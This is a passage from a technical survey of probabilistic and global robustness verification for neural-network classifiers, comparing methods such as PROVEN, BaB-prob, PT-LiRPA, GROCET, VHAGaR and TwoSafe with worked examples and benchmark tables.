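Gaussian noise can push an image outside the box in which the linear bound holds. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation to a third of the box's radius, ε, because 99.7% of a Gaussian lies within three standard deviations. But that percentage applies to each pixel separately, and with 784 independent pixels at this limit, all of them stay inside the box only 12% of the time. To keep 99.7% of noisy images inside, the standard deviation has to be about ε/4.6.

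PROVEN is sound but incomplete. In the earlier example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) with inputs uniform on the unit square, the probability that f ≤ 0.6 is 0.84. Linear bounds with equal slopes show only that f is between 0 and 1, so PROVEN can only bound this probability between 0 and 1.

### Enclosing the noise in an ellipsoid

Another early approach, from *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019), is to choose an ellipsoid that contains the noisy input with probability p and try to prove that the network is safe for every input in the ellipsoid. If the proof succeeds, the output is safe with probability at least p.

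For Gaussian noise, the chi-squared distribution gives the size of the ellipsoid. If a user knows only the mean and covariance of the noise, Chebyshev's inequality gives a larger ellipsoid that works for every distribution with that mean and covariance. With 784 pixels and p = 0.95, the Chebyshev ellipsoid is 4.3 times as wide as the Gaussian one.

The proof describes each ReLU, y = max(0, z), by the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz, and adds a quadratic condition for every pair of neurons. Weighting and combining these conditions leads to a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose unknowns form a matrix. The conditions on pairs can capture some of the dependence between neurons that interval arithmetic discards. But a layer of 1,024 neurons has about 524,000 pairs, so the method suits only small networks.

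### BaB-prob: branches that fix neurons

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, combine PROVEN's calculation with branch and bound on neurons:

1. Start with a single branch that has no conditions, and bound its probability as PROVEN does.
2. Add up the lower bounds of all branches, and separately the upper bounds. Stop if the total lower bound reaches the required probability or the total upper bound falls below it.
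3. Take the branch with the widest gap between its bounds and choose an unstable neuron. Create one branch in which the neuron is active and one in which it is inactive.
4. Recompute the linear bounds in both new branches, where this neuron no longer needs an approximation. Bound the probability of each branch and return to step 2.

Each split fixes one binary variable a of the mixed-integer encoding to 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. A MIP solver branches on the same variables but needs only the smallest output in each branch, whereas BaB-prob has to measure each branch's probability.

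The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is a linear function of the pixels, so requiring the neuron to be active restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane. Several such conditions, together with a positive linear bound on the margin, define a polytope, and BaB-prob needs the probability that a noisy image falls inside it. Pre-activations in deeper layers are not linear in the pixels, so BaB-prob uses their linear bounds. The lower bound on the branch's probability counts only inputs for which these linear bounds prove every condition, and the upper bound counts every input they do not rule out.

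One split, on the sign of x1 − x2, solves the example exactly. Where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, f equals x1 − x2, and the inputs with f ≤ 0.6 form a polygon with an area of 0.42. The polygon in the other branch has the same area, so the total is 0.84. Splitting the inputs took 96 interval computations to narrow the answer to between 0.781 and 0.883.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks. A network has finitely many neurons, and once a branch has fixed every unstable one, its linear bounds are exact and its two probabilities are equal. The proof also holds when the true probability exactly equals the threshold, whereas input splitting may never finish in that case. Completeness is of little practical use for a network with thousands of unstable neurons.

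### Which neuron to split

Splitting on a deep neuron has a cost that splitting on an input does not. For some inputs, the neuron's linear bounds leave open whether it is active. Those inputs count towards neither branch's lower bound, and they may count towards both upper bounds. Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of such inputs the neuron's uncertainty level:

q = P(lower linear bound on z < 0 ≤ upper linear bound on z).

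A split with q = 3% can reduce the lower bound by up to three percentage points, which is a lot if the required probability is 95%. Later splits can recover this loss only by tightening the bounds on that neuron.

A first-layer neuron has q = 0 because its two linear bounds coincide. The same is true of a neuron in any later layer once the branch has fixed all the unstable neurons in earlier layers. BaB-prob-ordered, the simpler of the two splitting rules, always splits on an unstable neuron from the earliest layer that has one, so q is zero for every neuron it chooses.

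The other rule, BaB+BaBSR-prob, ranks the neurons by a score from Bunel and colleagues that estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound on the output. It then splits on the highest-ranked neuron with an uncertainty level of at most 1%.

### Results on images

Wang and Tsiotras compared both rules with PROVEN, which they reimplemented because its code is not public, and with PV, the input-splitting program of Boetius and colleagues. For each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network, they chose 30 training images that the network classified correctly and added Gaussian noise to them. Each program had to determine whether the right class outscores one randomly chosen wrong class with probability at least 95%. It succeeded if it proved either answer within 120 seconds.

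This is a mild test, partly because the noise on a pixel had a standard deviation of at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The right class also had to outscore only one wrong class, which is easier than outscoring all nine. If it had a 95% chance of outscoring each one, the nine failure rates could add up to 45%, so the network would be guaranteed to choose the right class only 55% of the time.

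| Network | PROVEN | Input splitting (PV) | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 2 layers of 256 | 70.00% | 33.33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 10 layers of 1,024 | 6.67% | 6.67% | 56.67% | 20.00% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers, 32 channels | 23.33% | 0% | 53.33% | 83.33% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 10 layers of 1,024 | 50.00% | 43.33% | 100% | 83.33% |
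| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers, 32 channels | 3.33% | 0% | 13.33% | 33.33% |

BaB-prob-ordered did better on fully connected networks, and BaB+BaBSR-prob did better on convolutional ones, where it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits. A convolutional layer can contain tens of thousands of neurons, and BaB-prob-ordered splits on the neurons in the first layer whether or not they affect the output. The semidefinite method ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 problem.

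Input splitting never solved more of these problems than PROVEN, even though PROVEN makes only a single pass, which takes a few hundredths of a second. This is probably because PV counts a box only when the property holds throughout it. PROVEN can also count just the part of the box where its linear bound is positive, and most of the noise may fall there.

### How the number of inputs decides the winner

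Wang and Tsiotras also ran the programs on networks from the 2025 verification competition, with Gaussian noise in place of the original input regions. Sorted by number of inputs, the success rates show where each kind of splitting works:

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting (PV) | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2 to 5 | 0% | 91.67% | 100% | 100% |
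| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20.00% | 100% | 95.00% | 81.67% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.22% | 92.47% | 48.39% | 47.85% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35.32% | 41.50% | 99.07% | 99.79% |
| ReluSplitter, MNIST | 784 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 100% | 96.25% |
| CORA | 784 to 3,072 | 19.44% | 17.22% | 58.89% | 34.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49.00% | 7.00% | 52.00% | 57.00% |

On ACAS Xu, input splitting solved almost twice as many problems as neuron splitting. Twenty levels of input splits halve each of the five inputs four times, which tightens the bounds substantially, while twenty neuron splits may leave many of the network's 300 neurons unstable. With 30 inputs, neuron splitting already does better.

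The number of unstable neurons also matters. Neuron splitting solved all of the Cersyve problems and input splitting did not, even though the networks have at most five inputs. On CIFAR-100, PROVEN's single pass had a 49% success rate, and branching raised it only to 57%. Wang and Tsiotras left out the larger CIFAR-100 networks because of memory limits, and doubled the noise radius because the original was too small to be a challenge.

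### Sampling inside the certificates

BaB-prob is deterministic in theory, but the program that produced these results is only probably sound. The probability of a polytope under high-dimensional Gaussian noise has no simple formula, so the program estimates each probability by drawing 100,000 noisy images and counting how many satisfy the branch's linear conditions. Bernstein's inequality, which unlike Hoeffding's accounts for the variance, then gives a confidence level for the verdict.

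The confidence exceeded 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the problems that Wang and Tsiotras counted as solved, which included those with lower confidence. These levels are slightly optimistic because the calculation uses estimated probabilities where the inequality requires the true ones. Running the program until its confidence is high enough also means checking the result several times, and each check is another chance to accept a wrong answer.

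When a certificate depends on sampling, plain sampling is a serious alternative. If 180 noisy copies of an image are all classified correctly, the probability of the right class is at least 95% with 99.99% confidence. This check takes a fraction of a second, needs no linear bounds and covers all nine wrong classes at once. The success rates can therefore be used to rank the verifiers, but they do not show that a verifier is the best tool for a 95% requirement. PROVEN's formula for bounded noise, by contrast, needs no sampling.

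### Patches on traffic signs

Random changes can also affect only part of an image. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, consider a sticker or a patch of sunlight that covers a small part of a traffic sign. They model it as a rectangle in which every pixel can take any colour. With three colour values per pixel, a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels has 27 to 108 values. Their program, PREMAP2, estimates the share of all possible patch contents that leave the classification correct.

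PREMAP2 splits on neurons, prioritizing those with the loosest linear approximations. In each branch, the linear lower bound defines a polytope of contents that provably leave the class unchanged. Further splits increase the total volume of these polytopes, and PREMAP2 stops when they cover 90% of all contents that leave the class unchanged.

On a convolutional network for traffic signs, PREMAP2 reached this target within ten minutes for 70% of the patches. Its predecessor PREMAP, which also splits on neurons, reached it for 36%, and the input-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues reached it for 13%. On a fully connected network, the figures were 85%, 50% and 29% respectively.

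Every patch content inside a polytope is provably harmless, but the volumes of the polytopes are estimated from random samples. With 2,000 samples, the 90% confidence interval was less than one percentage point wide for most patches. The share of contents proven harmless helps assess the risk from accidental stains and reflections, but a high share offers little protection against an attacker, who would search for the harmful 1% even if the other 99% were harmless.

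PREMAP2 can also weight its samples to represent a non-uniform distribution, which Björklund and colleagues did for an income network with five inputs and 15 hidden neurons. In about 35 seconds per group, PREMAP2 bounded the acceptance rate at no more than 0.532 for women and no less than 0.669 for men, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is at most 0.80. After ten minutes, input splitting had narrowed this ratio only to between 0.66 and 0.88. Neuron splitting can therefore outperform input splitting even with few inputs if the network is small.

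Sampling error is a bigger problem in this setting, because few of the uniform samples land where the population model assigns most of the probability. On a network with two hidden neurons, PREMAP2's estimate for women averaged 0.584, above the interval of 0.564 to 0.574 from input splitting. The estimates varied by about 0.026 between runs, which could explain the disagreement.

### Trading certainty for tighter bounds

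A verifier can also use sampling earlier, when it computes the limits on each neuron. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) run random inputs from the neighbourhood through the network and record the smallest and largest pre-activation of every neuron. They widen these limits by a margin from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, and pass them to CROWN or a similar method. Narrower limits bring the two lines that bound each ReLU closer together.

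PROVEN bounds the probability of failure under random noise, whereas PT-LiRPA gives at least 99% confidence that no input in the neighbourhood fails. PT-LiRPA uses random inputs only to obtain this result, which involves no input distribution.

On a toy network with a true output range of −33.0 to 18.9, interval arithmetic gave bounds of −56 to 32, and CROWN gave −42 to 24.3. PT-LiRPA raised CROWN's lower bound to −34.9 and left the upper bound unchanged. On a three-layer MNIST network, PT-LiRPA increased the average certified radius over ten images from 0.031 to 0.067. Its largest gain over CROWN was a factor of 3.6, on a CIFAR-10 network. On another CIFAR-10 network, randomized smoothing certified a larger radius than PT-LiRPA (0.0063 against 0.0047), but that radius applies to a modified classifier that averages its answers over many noisy copies of the image.

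Marzari and colleagues also report a radius 1.9 times PROVEN's on the three-layer MNIST network. They took PROVEN's radius from its original paper, where CROWN's average radius was only 0.024. Dividing each method's radius by the CROWN radius from the same experiment reduces the advantage to about 1.5 times. Even this comparison is loose, because the two methods' radii belong to different claims.

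There is some reason to doubt the 99% confidence. In the earlier example of a first-layer neuron with 784 weights of equal size, the pre-activation deviates most from its clean-image value when all 784 pixels are at their limits together, and random inputs almost never come close to this. Among 350,000 uniform samples, the number that Marzari and colleagues use, the largest deviation is typically only about a tenth of the true maximum. In one of their experiments with this sample size, the extra margin averaged 8% of the smallest observed value, which would not close such a gap.

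The confidence therefore depends on an assumption about how pre-activations are distributed near their extremes. Marzari and colleagues note that a ReLU network meets this assumption only after the verifier has split all the neurons. Encouragingly, the bounds from PT-LiRPA contained the exact ranges of all ten outputs of an MNIST network in one check, but that check covered only one image.

### From noisy copies to new images

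A bound for one image applies only to noisy copies of that image, and a new handwritten digit is not a noisy copy of an old one. Even the two most similar MNIST test images are 0.33 apart, which is about 50 standard deviations of the noise in Wang and Tsiotras's experiment. Adding noise to every test image produces a distribution over images, but practically none of its probability lies near the new digits the network will receive.

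A claim about new images therefore needs the same second step as certified accuracy. If a verifier proves for 9,000 of 10,000 fresh test images that the classifier picks the right class under noise with probability at least 95%, then with 99.9% confidence the same is true of at least 88.1% of new images. The classifier then picks the right class for a new image with fresh noise with probability at least 0.881 × 0.95, or 83.7%.

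If only this overall rate matters, it is simpler to add noise once to each test image and count the correct answers. The two-step result is more informative because it shows that nearly all noise is harmless for most images, whereas an overall rate of 84% could also mean that every image fails 16% of the time.

The success rates of BaB-prob can't be used for such a calculation, because the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images came from the training set and a success may be a proof that the network fails the requirement. Even with 30 images from outside the training set, and a proof for each that the network meets the requirement, the margin at 99.9% confidence would be 34 percentage points.

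## Global robustness: using mixed-integer programming to cover every input

A proof that covers every input in a domain holds under every distribution on that domain. It therefore requires no test set or input model, and it remains valid if the distribution shifts within the domain. Global robustness applies this idea by requiring the network to be stable under small input changes throughout the domain, not only around test samples. Mixed-integer programming can check this exactly for small networks, while larger ones require approximations.

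### Two copies of one network

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as (δ, ε)-globally robust on a domain if any two inputs in that domain that differ by at most δ have scores that differ by less than ε.

A local check fixes one of the two inputs at a test sample, but a global check lets both vary, so the mixed-integer program contains the network twice. One copy receives input x and the other x′, and linear constraints keep each coordinate of x′ within δ of the same coordinate of x. Each copy has its own ReLU constraints and binary variables. The solver maximises f(x′) − f(x), which gives the largest output change that a permitted input change can cause anywhere in the domain.

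For the example network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) on the unit square, the program has four binary variables. Changing each input by at most δ changes x1 − x2 by at most 2δ, so the distance between the inputs also changes by at most 2δ. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), for example, raises f from 0 to 0.2. The solver returns exactly 2δ. Cheaper calculations give different answers:

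- **Bounding each copy separately:** Interval arithmetic places each output between 0 and 2, so the difference could be as large as 2. Even the exact range, 0 to 1, allows a difference of 1. Neither bound shrinks with δ, so both are useless for small changes.
- **Tracking differences with intervals:** Each pre-activation changes by at most 2δ. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each neuron's output also changes by at most 2δ, and the sum changes by at most 4δ.
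- **Tracking differences with linear bounds:** If a pre-activation changes by Δz, the neuron's output rises by at most (Δz + 2δ)/2. The two values of Δz always add up to zero, so the sum of these bounds is exactly 2δ.

Global robustness is much harder to verify than local robustness, according to Katz and colleagues, because the second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs and a large domain leaves fewer of them stable. Their solver, Reluplex, could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness for only a few dozen. As a compromise, they suggested checking a limit on how much the scores change around individual samples. This was still slow on an ACAS Xu network, where one of five sample points took more than ten hours when they ran the checks one after another.

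### Why a classifier needs a confidence threshold

Only a classifier that gives every input the same class can meet the simplest global requirement, which is that no small change to an input ever alters the class. If a classifier uses at least two classes on a box of inputs, the box contains a decision boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close.

Limiting how much the output can change avoids this problem, because scores can change gradually across a boundary. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) still require inputs to keep their class, but only where the network is confident. They define confidence as the score of the chosen class minus the highest other score, and look for the lowest threshold such that every input with at least that confidence keeps its class.

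Suppose the example network classifies a pair of numbers as "far" if f is above 1/2 and as "near" otherwise, with the distance between f and 1/2 as its confidence. If each input can change by up to 0.1, f can change by up to 0.2, so every pair with a confidence above 0.2 (f above 0.7 or below 0.3) keeps its class. The guarantee does not cover the other pairs.

### Interleaving the two copies

An exact program for two copies of the network quickly becomes too slow to solve. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, therefore add variables for the difference between the two copies at every hidden neuron. With these variables, they can approximate the network and still bound how far apart the copies are.

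The paper's example is ReLU(a − b), with a = ReLU(x1 + x2/2) and b = ReLU(x2 − x1/2). Both inputs range from −1 to 1 and can change by up to 0.1. The exact limit on the output change is 0.2. Solving the network one layer at a time gives a limit of 1.5 if the program bounds the two copies of the network separately, but 0.3 if it also bounds the differences between them. Replacing every ReLU with linear constraints gives 2.85 without the differences and 0.275 with them.

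The full algorithm bounds the differences a few layers at a time, using linear constraints for most neurons and keeping binary variables only for those where the linear approximation could have the largest error. Wang and colleagues first tested it on small networks that predict cars' fuel consumption. With 32 hidden neurons, the exact program took 74 seconds and the approximation took 5. With 64, the exact program had not produced an answer after 24 hours, while the approximation took 50 seconds. Where the exact answer was available, the approximate limit was between 13% and 40% higher.

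*A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GROCET, which replaces the optimisation with linear bound propagation on a graphics card. Like CROWN, GROCET works backwards from the output, but it propagates the differences between the two copies instead of the neurons' values. To tighten the result, it splits on whether a neuron's pre-activation is higher or lower in the second copy. The table compares the two methods for one output of each network. The attack searches around every image in the dataset for the largest output change, so the true limit lies between its result and the certified ones.

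| Network | Hidden neurons | Change per pixel | Output change found by attack | Limit from interleaved encoding | Limit from GROCET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,416 | 2/255 | 0.347 | 0.578 (4.8 h) | 0.446 (0.3 h) |
| MNIST | 3,872 | 2/255 | 0.453 | 0.874 (3.3 h) | 0.718 (1.3 h) |
| MNIST | 5,824 | 2/255 | 0.519 | 1.521 (3.5 h) | 1.412 (2.8 h) |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,352 | 0.001 | 0.817 | 291 (5.7 h) | 261 (1 h) |
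| CIFAR-10 | 10,816 | 0.001 | 1.136 | 1,287 (31 h) | 848 (28 h) |

The MNIST limits are tight enough to use. For the smallest network, GROCET limits the change in one output to 0.446 and in another to 0.398. If one of these outputs leads the other by more than the sum, 0.844, no change of up to 2/255 per pixel can reverse their order, whatever the image. The CIFAR-10 limits are hundreds of times larger than the largest change the attack found, so they have no practical value. Penalizing GROCET's limit during training reduced it from 848 to 56 on the largest network, but test accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.4%.

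A limit on the output change is most useful when the network's output is a measurement. Wang and colleagues simulated a cruise control system in which a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a small colour image. They showed that the system stays safe as long as the estimate is off by no more than 0.14. They used their algorithm to prove that, for every image in the domain, changing each pixel by up to 2/255 shifts the estimate by at most 0.0568. They added 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error, for a total of 0.1298, which is below the limit of 0.14. This does not guarantee safety, because 0.0730 is only the largest error on the images in their dataset, and a new image could produce a larger one. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of up to 2/255, the error never exceeded 0.14. With attacks of up to 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe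 state.

### VHAGaR: searching for the most confident failure

To find a confidence threshold, VHAGaR, the verifier of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, searches for the highest-confidence input whose class a permitted change can alter. That input's confidence is the threshold, apart from a tiny difference due to numerical precision. Computing the threshold directly would require a constraint that holds for all inputs and all permitted changes, which a MIP solver cannot accept.

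VHAGaR runs as part of MIPVerify and encodes the network twice. The solver keeps a lower limit on the threshold, based on the failures it has found so far, and an upper limit above which it has ruled out failures. A user can stop the solver at any time and keep the interval between the two limits.

Two additions speed up the search. The first exploits the similar behavior of many neurons in both copies. If the change blackens a single pixel, every first-layer neuron with zero weight on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so its two copies can share a binary variable. If a first-layer neuron has a positive weight on the pixel, its value can only decrease, so a neuron that is inactive for the original image is also inactive for the changed one. VHAGaR extends such relations to later layers when the signs of the weights allow it.

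The second addition is an attack with no fixed starting image. It takes up to 10,000 inputs, including random ones, with a wide range of confidences, and adjusts the inputs and their perturbations together. It tries to raise the network's confidence in each original input while making it misclassify the changed one. The best result gives the solver a lower limit, and the neurons' states in the successful cases give it starting values for the binary variables. On an MNIST network with 540 neurons, the plain encoding still had a wide interval after ten minutes. With both additions, VHAGaR found the exact threshold in 72 seconds.

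Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of images of clothing. The changes to the images included adjusting brightness or contrast, shifting, rotating by a fixed angle, blackening squares, and making small independent changes to every pixel. With a three-hour timeout, the average gap between the lower and upper limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. These numbers are hard to interpret because a network's scores have no fixed scale. A gap of 1.9 is small if the network's typical confidence is 50, but large if it is 3.

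### Following pairs of inputs with zonotopes

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) define confidence differently, as the largest output of the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Their tool, TwoSafe, checks whether a network is globally robust above a chosen confidence.

TwoSafe represents each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols that can each take any value from −1 to 1. A set of points described in this way is a zonotope. Quantities that share a symbol vary together, so zonotopes preserve dependencies that intervals lose. For an input between 0 and 1 that can change by 0.1, TwoSafe writes the two copies as

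x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b  and  x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c.

The shared symbol a moves both copies across the domain, while b and c move them apart. The copies differ by 0.05(b − c), which is at most 0.1, and every permitted pair of inputs has this form. TwoSafe passes the two copies and their difference through the network together. A linear program then checks whether the copies can end up in different classes with enough confidence.

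If the result is inconclusive, TwoSafe halves the range of a symbol and tries again. Halving the range of the symbol a gives two overlapping input ranges, 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1, and every permitted pair fits into at least one of them. Cutting the input range at 0.5 for both copies would miss pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51. Katz and colleagues had suggested dividing the domain among several machines, which would need a similar overlap.

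The usual requirement applies even if the network is highly confident about only one of the two inputs. If a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% confident that the picture shows a cat, the network fails at any threshold below 95%. Athavale and colleagues introduce a weaker, symmetric version that counts a failure only if the network is confident in both answers. This suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version within two hours.

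| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Change per input | Confidence in one input | Confidence in both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

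Researchers had previously verified this kind of robustness only for networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The activity network, which uses sensor data to tell whether someone is walking or standing, has by far the most inputs, yet TwoSafe verified it without any splitting. The network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. For changes of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found two nearby inputs that the network confidently assigned to different classes.

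The ACAS Xu proof covers only a small part of the network's input domain, despite the term "global". It applies only to the region of property 2, where the intruder is distant and slow and the aircraft is fast. Each speed is confined to a twentieth of its range, so this region makes up at most 1/400 of the domain.

### Splitting on differences

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to limits on the output change and addresses where to split when linear bounds are too loose. Its tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference between the two copies, as GROCET does. SABRE estimates how much splitting each neuron would tighten the final bound, then chooses the neuron with the largest estimate.

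Splitting on a difference tightens the link between the copies but leaves the ReLUs approximate. SABRE is therefore incomplete, unlike a search that eventually fixes every neuron in both copies as active or inactive. To compare the two methods, Fukuda and colleagues first ran RaVeN, an earlier tool that bounds differences without splitting, on 817 problems. They then applied both kinds of splitting to the problems RaVeN could not solve, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours.

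| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Solved without splitting | Added by splitting on neurons | Added by splitting on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. On CIFAR-10, when the two inputs could differ by only 1/256 per pixel, splitting on neurons solved 16 additional problems and SABRE solved 5. At 3/256, splitting on neurons solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. Splitting on neurons probably did better at 1/256 because small input changes leave little difference between the copies to split on, while this network has many unstable neurons.

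The image problems in this comparison are global only in a narrow sense, because both inputs must stay within 2/256 to 12/256 of a chosen seed image in every pixel. A proof covers all pairs of inputs inside that box, but a new photograph will almost certainly fall outside it. SABRE can handle larger networks than VHAGaR partly because it searches a far smaller domain.

### The objection that most inputs are meaningless

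When the domain contains every possible image, almost all of it is noise. The input that determines VHAGaR's threshold could therefore be a pattern of grey pixels that no scanner would produce, and it would still raise the threshold for real digits.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that excluding meaningless inputs would require a formal description of the meaningful ones, which generally does not exist. Without one, a guarantee for all inputs at least covers every meaningful input that the network classifies with enough confidence. This is a good defence of the guarantee's soundness, but it doesn't lower the threshold. If noise pushes the threshold above the network's confidence on most real images, the guarantee covers few of the images that matter.

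The comparison with sampling suggests how large the effect could be. A search for failures around images from the dataset produced a lower limit on the threshold that was 9.2 times smaller than VHAGaR's. This could mean that realistic images missing from the dataset fail at much higher confidence, which would be a strong argument for checking every input. It could also mean that VHAGaR's worst failures occur on noise rather than realistic images. We can't tell which from the ratio alone, but inspecting the inputs VHAGaR finds might show us.

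A threshold can also be so high that no input reaches it, in which case the guarantee holds only because it applies to nothing. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs that reached the required confidence and found some for every network except ACAS Xu, so the two-hour ACAS Xu proofs may not cover any inputs.

The objection is weaker when the network has a few physical inputs, because most combinations of distance, angles and speeds could occur in flight. For images, the remedy is to restrict the domain to realistic inputs, such as those an image generator can produce.

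### What a MIP can contribute to a probability

A MIP solver can help compute a probability but cannot do so by itself, because it optimises and does not integrate.

Once VHAGaR has found a confidence threshold, individual images can be checked without a verifier. A user can run the network on fresh test images, count those whose confidence exceeds the threshold for their class, and bound the share among new images in the same way as for certified accuracy. If the population changes, the threshold remains valid and the user only has to repeat the count. Comparing an image's confidence with the threshold could also replace the verifier run that Liu and colleagues propose for each image a deployed network receives.

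In the example with "near" and "far" pairs, the threshold is 0.2. For uniform inputs, f is above 0.7 with probability 0.09 and below 0.3 with probability 0.51, so the classifier is robust with probability at least 0.60. However, a single worst-case input sets the threshold for the whole domain, so checking each image locally could certify many images that fall below it.

A program that divides the domain into boxes can use a MIP solver to check exactly the boxes that linear bounds leave undecided. Take g = ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1/2) on the unit square and the property g ≤ 0.6. Linear bounds show only that g is at most 3/4, but a MIP solver finds the true maximum of 1/2, which proves in one step that the property holds with probability 1. But exact answers do not help with boxes that contain both safe and unsafe inputs. Marzari and colleagues' exact algorithm for the violation rate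 uses a complete verifier in this way, and it finished on small networks with two inputs but not on small networks with five.

**Listing the linear regions.** Each setting of the binary variables fixes which neurons are active, and the network is linear on the inputs that produce that setting. A solver can list the possible settings by finding one, adding a constraint that excludes it, and searching again. For f, only two of the four settings correspond to regions with positive area, and these regions match the two branches from which BaB-prob gets the exact probability that f ≤ 0.6. ProbStar uses a similar method for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, but without a MIP solver. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

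If a distribution consists of finitely many known inputs, one can run the network on each. A MIP becomes useful when the scenarios share something unknown, such as the same error in a camera's calibration. For each scenario i, the program contains a copy of the network and a binary variable bᵢ that can equal 1 only if that scenario violates the property. Maximising the sum of the bᵢ, each multiplied by its scenario's probability, gives the highest probability of failure that any value of the shared unknown can cause.

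Suppose an input is (0.7, 0.2) with probability 0.5, (0.2, 0.7) with probability 0.3, and (0.4, 0.4) with probability 0.2. A shared error can shift each coordinate by up to 0.1, and f should stay below 0.6. Since f is never negative, the constraint f ≥ 0.6bᵢ for each shifted input is enough to encode failure. Checked separately, the first two inputs can each fail, so adding their probabilities gives an upper bound of 0.8 on the failure rate. But an error that raises x1 − x2 can make (0.7, 0.2) fail while making (0.2, 0.7) safer. No shared error can make both fail, so the highest failure probability is 0.5.

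Athavale and colleagues describe methods for a closely related problem, which is to check whether one perturbation can make a network misclassify every input in a fixed set. One of these methods, RABBit, uses branch and bound on individual neurons. The weighted version needs a copy of the network for every scenario, which limits its size. VHAGaR's largest program contains about 4,150 ReLUs across two copies of the network. That many would cover about 200 scenarios for a 20-neuron network, but only seven for a 550-neuron one.

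If the scenarios are independent samples with equal weights, the result extends to the population they came from, within a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality. The margin needs no correction for the number of possible errors, because the error that is worst for the population causes no more failures in the sample than the error the solver found. For 200 samples and 99.9% confidence, the margin is 13 percentage points.

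## Image generators and probabilistic programs as descriptions of realistic inputs

No formula separates realistic images from noise, but a program can generate images that look realistic. Some researchers therefore use such a program as the input model and either verify a network only on images the program can generate, or estimate how often the network fails on images the program generates at random. Both approaches leave out most of the meaningless inputs that a global check has to include, but their results apply to real images only to the extent that the program's output matches the distribution of real images.

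### Joining the generator to the network

An image generator is a neural network G that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into an image. After training, G turns random latent vectors, usually Gaussian or uniform, into images like those in its training dataset. The best-known kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.

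To verify a classifier C, one treats C(G(z)) as a single network with input z. The pixels G generates become hidden neurons, and the verifier only has to cover a region of latent vectors. Yang and Rinard's camera model has the same role in their road example, but they wrote it by hand.

Suppose the realistic inputs to the example network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) are the points

G(z) = (z, ReLU(2z − 1)), with z uniform between 0 and 1.

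These points form a bent line inside the unit square, and on this line f equals the smaller of z and 1 − z. So f ≤ 0.6 holds with probability 1, compared with 0.84 for uniform inputs on the whole square. Interval arithmetic first encloses the line in the full square and gives an upper bound of 2 on f, but repeatedly halving the range of z proves the property after 11 interval computations. Linear bounds prove it in one step if the lower bound on the generator's ReLU has slope 1/2.

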